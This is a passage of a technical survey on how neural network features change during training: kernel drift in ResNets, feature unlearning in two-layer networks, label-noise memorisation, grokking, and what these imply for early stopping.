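Most of the theory so far assumes that a model's features stay fixed during training. In ordinary image networks they change a great deal, so a late rise in test error may have causes that the linear theory leaves out. Theorists have analysed a few small networks that learn features. Some of these also have a best stopping time, but long training harms them in a different way. In other cases, stopping early prevents the network from generalising at all.

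### How far real kernels move

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. At various epochs they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the current weights, then trained that linear model with the best stopping time. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of switching at the start. The epoch of the switch would have made no difference if the kernel had stayed constant. When the switch came after 30 to 90 epochs, the linear model did about as well as the network trained for all 200. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slower, steady speed, even when the learning rate was constant.

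Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked how quickly the error falls as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in realistic artificial images, and compared it with two linear models, one using the network's own initial kernel and the other the kernel of an infinitely wide version. In each case the test error shrank roughly like $n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of examples:

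| Model | Exponent $b$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network, best stopping time | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Network, trained to the end | 0.292 | 11 times as much |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network, best stopping time | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Network's own initial kernel, best stopping time | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

On this task, changing the features mattered far more than stopping early. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards the error of the infinitely wide kernel.

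The two groups disagree about whether the kernel's improvement slows down, but both descriptions can fit the same run. Vyas and colleagues found that the improvement continued at a constant rate on logarithmic scales, from the first half epoch until the network classified over 95% of its training images correctly, which took 32 epochs. An error that falls by a tenth with every doubling of training time has a constant rate on those scales, yet it changes a lot between epochs 1 and 2 and hardly at all between epochs 31 and 32.

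*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer over 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs and barely after about 200. The measurement covers only ten training points, too few to rule out slow changes on other data. If a kernel does stop changing, linear theory could describe the rest of training, using the learned kernel instead of the initial one, but it would not explain how the network learned the features behind that kernel.

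### A network that learns a feature and then loses it

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed a network from its first steps until it had fitted all the noise in its labels. The network has $m$ hidden units and the output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Gradient flow on squared loss trains both the output weights $a_i$ and the hidden weights $w_i$, while keeping each $w_i$ at length 1. The inputs are random points in $d$ dimensions, and the labels are $y = \varphi(u\cdot x) + \text{noise}$. This is a single-index model, meaning that the label depends on the input only through its component along one direction, $u$. To predict well, the hidden units have to turn towards $u$. Their alignment $v = w_i\cdot u$ is close to 0 at the start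 and 1 when they point along $u$.

The number of examples is $n = \alpha m d$, so $\alpha$ is roughly the number of examples per weight. In the main example $\alpha$ is 0.3, so a network with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units would have 6,000 examples for about 20,000 weights.

No simple formula describes how the weights of such a network change during training, so Montanari and Urbani used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics. They first replaced the error on each training example, which is a random function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. They then let $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. In that limit, quantities such as the output weights, the alignment and the overlap between hidden weights at two different times no longer depend on the random draw of the data and satisfy a closed set of equations. If all the output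 weights start equal, every unit behaves alike and four functions are enough to describe the training. Montanari and Urbani solved these equations numerically for increasing widths and also worked out what happens when $m$ is very large.

If the output weights start at about 1, training goes through three regimes:

- **Times of about 1.** The hidden units turn towards $u$. Training error and test error fall together and stay nearly equal.
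- **Times between 1 and $m$.** The output weights grow slowly and the training error creeps down. The test error stays roughly constant.
- **Times of about $m$ and later.** The output weights grow to about $\sqrt m$ and the training error goes to zero. The alignment falls to about $1/\sqrt m$, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method.

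In one of their examples, the noise variance is 0.09 and the true rule has variance 1.07, of which a linear function of the input can explain 0.90. By the end of the first regime, a very wide network has a mean squared error of 0.09 on new labels, the lowest possible. Their formulas imply that the error rises to between 0.26 and 0.30 by the end of training.

The final network has kept only the linear part of the rule. Its linear response to $u\cdot x$ is proportional to $av$ and its cubic response to $av^3$. If $a$ grows from 1 to 10 while $v$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the linear response stays the same but the cubic response falls by a factor of 100. A fixed kernel with this amount of data can likewise learn only the linear part.

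### Why wider networks overfit later here

The output weights have to grow because small ones cannot fit the noise. Peter Bartlett's 1996 theorem implies that the network's ability to match random labels is at most proportional to $a/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, where $a$ is the average size of the output weights. To fit noise with standard deviation $\tau$, $a$ must therefore be at least a constant times $\tau\sqrt{\alpha m}$, so a network a hundred times as wide needs output weights ten times as large. Once the network has learned the feature, the output weights also grow more slowly in wider networks, at a rate of about $1/m$ at first. Everything else adjusts quickly, so the errors at any moment are close to those of a network trained from the start with its output weights fixed at their current size.

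This comparison holds $\alpha$ fixed, so the wider network also gets more training data. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Chai and Xiong's finding that larger language models overfit sooner on the same text.

Starting with output weights of about $\sqrt m$ makes training lazy, and the network never learns the feature. By a time of about $1/m$ it has learned the linear part of the rule. The hidden weights then move a long way, but only at right angles to $u$, so the training error falls while the test error does not change. If the initial output weights are above a certain threshold, the network fits all the noise at times of about 1. Otherwise the output weights must grow first, which takes a time of order $m$, and the test error rises further. In the example above, the test error would settle at 0.26 or more before this rise, so even with the best stopping time it would be nearly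 three times as high as with small initial weights.

### What is proved and what is approximate

Montanari and Urbani proved two results without the Gaussian approximation, for bounded and sufficiently smooth functions $\sigma$. First, the output weights grow at most in proportion to time, so the gap between test and training error stays small at times well below $m^{1/4}$. Second, the network follows the equations of the first regime up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$. For 10,000 hidden units, ignoring constants, these times are 10 and about 2, whereas the approximate theory predicts that overfitting starts at a time of about 10,000.

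The proofs therefore rule out very early overfitting, but the evidence for the long quiet period and the unlearning comes from the approximation and numerical solutions, which do not determine exactly how the time of unlearning grows with $m$. Simulations of real networks with 200 inputs, trained by stochastic gradient descent, closely matched the predicted curves. The full analysis covers only one relevant direction and inputs without structure, which are far simpler than photographs or text.

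Unlearning, the loss of learned features, may not be inevitable. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) shows that stochastic gradient descent keeps features along some training paths and loses them along others.

### Wrong labels in a network that learns features

In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied classification with flipped labels. Each input has two patches. One contains a fixed pattern $\mu$ whose sign gives the true class, and the other contains random noise in $d$ dimensions. The network is a small convolutional one with fixed output weights and small initial weights, trained with two-class cross-entropy. One can write its hidden weights as a sum of the pattern and the training examples' noise patches, and the size of each part shows how far the network has learned the pattern and memorised each example.

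Two stages follow:

1. The network learns the pattern faster than it memorises any single noise patch. At the end of this stage it classifies every correctly labelled example as labelled, and gives every mislabelled example its true class.
2. As usual with cross-entropy, each mislabelled example now pulls harder on the weights than a correctly labelled one. The network memorises the noise patches of a fixed share of the mislabelled examples, until these outweigh the pattern and the network predicts the wrong labels.

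In the first stage, the network learns the pattern faster than the noise because all the examples share the pattern. With $n$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the ratio of the pattern's learning speed to the noise's is roughly $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(\sigma^2 d)$. The theorem assumes that this ratio stays constant as the problem grows, so the two speeds remain comparable. The ratio was 20 in the simulation, which used 100 examples.

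Stopping at the end of the first stage gives a test error of at most $e^{-d/(Cn)}$ for some constant $C$, which is tiny because the theorem requires $d$ to be larger than about $n^2$. If training continues until the loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the share of flipped labels, so at least 10% when 20% of the labels in each class are flipped. With clean labels, the test error is small even at the end of training. The right stopping time depends on quantities that are unknown in practice, so Han and colleagues suggest using validation accuracy to find it. At the end of the first stage, all correctly labelled examples have a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and all mislabelled ones have a loss above it, which supports methods that discard examples with a high loss.

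In this theorem, the harm from late training again depends on how closely new inputs resemble the mislabelled training examples. The test set is unusual because each input contains the noise patch of a random training example, with some fresh noise added, to imitate backgrounds that recur in real images. With so many dimensions, an entirely new noise patch would be almost perpendicular to all the memorised ones, so memorising them should barely affect the prediction.

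Han and colleagues also trained VGG, a deep convolutional network, on aeroplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. The share of mislabelled images that it assigned to the wrong class fell at first and then rose to 100%. They used a method that traces which pixels influence a prediction. These pixels were on wings and outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but in scattered parts of the background at epochs 81 and 121, which suggests that the features themselves got worse. Test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels, but that comparison does not show how much stopping early would have helped.

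### Grokking

Features can also improve long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer with about 400,000 weights on arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, with half of all possible equations used for training. The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000, then rose to nearly perfect at about a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking.

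A patience rule would have ended this run almost at once. The training set has 4,656 of the $97 \times 96 = 9{,}312$ equations, so an epoch takes about nine steps with batches of 512. The validation loss was lowest at around step 100, then rose until about step 100,000 before it fell again. A patience of 20 epochs, the value Apicella and colleagues tested, allows about 180 steps without a new minimum. Training would have ended near step 280 and returned the network from step 100, whose accuracy on new equations was about 1%, close to guessing. The patience would have had to exceed 11,000 epochs for training to continue until the loss fell again.

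*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay between fitting the training data and generalising as the result of a late change in features. At first the network is lazy, fitting the training data as well as it can with its initial kernel. If that kernel suits the task badly, the network predicts poorly on new inputs. Its features change slowly, and the test error falls only once they have improved.

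They demonstrated this in a network with one hidden layer trained to learn the square of one component of a $D$-dimensional input. With its initial kernel, the network learns linear functions at a rate of $1/D$ and quadratic ones at $2c/D^2$, where $c$ sets the strength of the quadratic part of each hidden unit. With $D = 100$ and $c = 0.25$, it learns linear functions 200 times faster. The true rule has no linear part, so the network first fits its training labels with linear functions that don't help it predict new examples, and the test error rises. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the hidden weights turn towards the right direction and the test error falls. If the network kept its initial kernel, it would need on the order of $D^2/(2c)$ examples, or 20,000 here. A network that learns features can need only on the order of $D$. Grokking occurs between these limits, when there are too few examples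 for the initial kernel but enough for the network to learn better features.

The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that vary how lazy training is. Multiplying the network's output by a larger number, and adjusting the learning rate to match, makes training lazier without changing the size of the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues found that this lengthened the delay, and that a small enough multiplier removed it. The same adjustment worked for handwritten digits and for a transformer that learned modular addition. A network whose initial kernel suited the task badly could reach a lower final error than one whose initial kernel suited it better, because it had to learn features.

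### Other accounts of the delay

Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay, which gradually replaces a solution with large weights by one with smaller weights. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay, in a network whose weights grew throughout training, so weight decay cannot be the only cause, though it can speed up the change. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a much slower phase that leads to the solution with learned features. Large initial weights also make training lazier, which may explain how Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it on arithmetic, in *Omnigrok*.

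Delayed generalisation can occur without any change in features. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are closely related to kernel models. In a linear model, test error can also fall late because most of the signal lies in a direction that the model learns slowly, as in Heckel and Yilmaz's account of double descent. To distinguish this cause from feature change, one has to measure the kernel during training or vary how lazy the network is.

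A lazy start does not guarantee grokking either. Montanari and Urbani's lazy networks never learned the right direction, and long training made them worse. Montanari and Urbani used noisy labels, while Kumar and colleagues used exact ones, and the two studies also differed in which weights they trained. No experiment has varied these two factors separately, so it is unclear how much label noise prevents grokking.

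Plateaus can make a patience rule stop training too early, even when a network learns features from the start. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) shows that with very small initial weights the loss falls in steps. Each hidden unit stays almost inactive while it turns towards a useful direction, then grows quickly and lowers the loss. The paper's loss is averaged over all possible inputs, so a validation curve would have the same plateaus. In the simplest networks, the first plateau lengthens logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, so reducing them from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles its length. In networks whose inactive units respond more weakly, the same change can make it a hundred times as long.

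### How the reason for stopping differs from linear theory

In a linear model started at zero, the bias never rises during training, so any harm from training too long comes only from label noise. Averaging the predictions of many overtrained models, each trained on the same inputs with independently drawn label noise, would remove that harm.

In Montanari and Urbani's network, the bias itself rises. At least four fifths of the extra squared error at the end of their example comes from losing the cubic part of the rule, and the rest comes from output unrelated to the rule. Averaging many fully trained networks could remove the unrelated output but not restore the cubic part. Stopping this network early therefore preserves a feature as well as keeping out noise.

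The advice on when to stop changes too:

- **Width.** In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, the best stopping time of a linear model does not depend on the number of features. In Montanari and Urbani's network, the period in which stopping works lengthens roughly in proportion to the width, if the data grow with it. A wide network might therefore show no late harm in a run of ordinary length, although nobody has tested whether this explains the flat curves of large image networks.
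- **Amount of data.** For a kernel model with noisy labels, more data usually means training for longer. In grokking, more data brings generalisation sooner. When Power and colleagues trained on 25% to 30% of another table, each percentage point of data they removed lengthened the median time to 99% accuracy by 40% to 50%. Five points fewer would take five to eight times as long.
- **Scale of the output.** In a lazy network whose initial output is zero, multiplying the output by a constant only changes the speed of training, and adjusting the learning rate cancels the effect. Outside lazy training, the same change can decide whether the network generalises at step 1,000 or much later, with the same data and the same noise. A stopping time calculated from the noise and the initial kernel would miss this completely.
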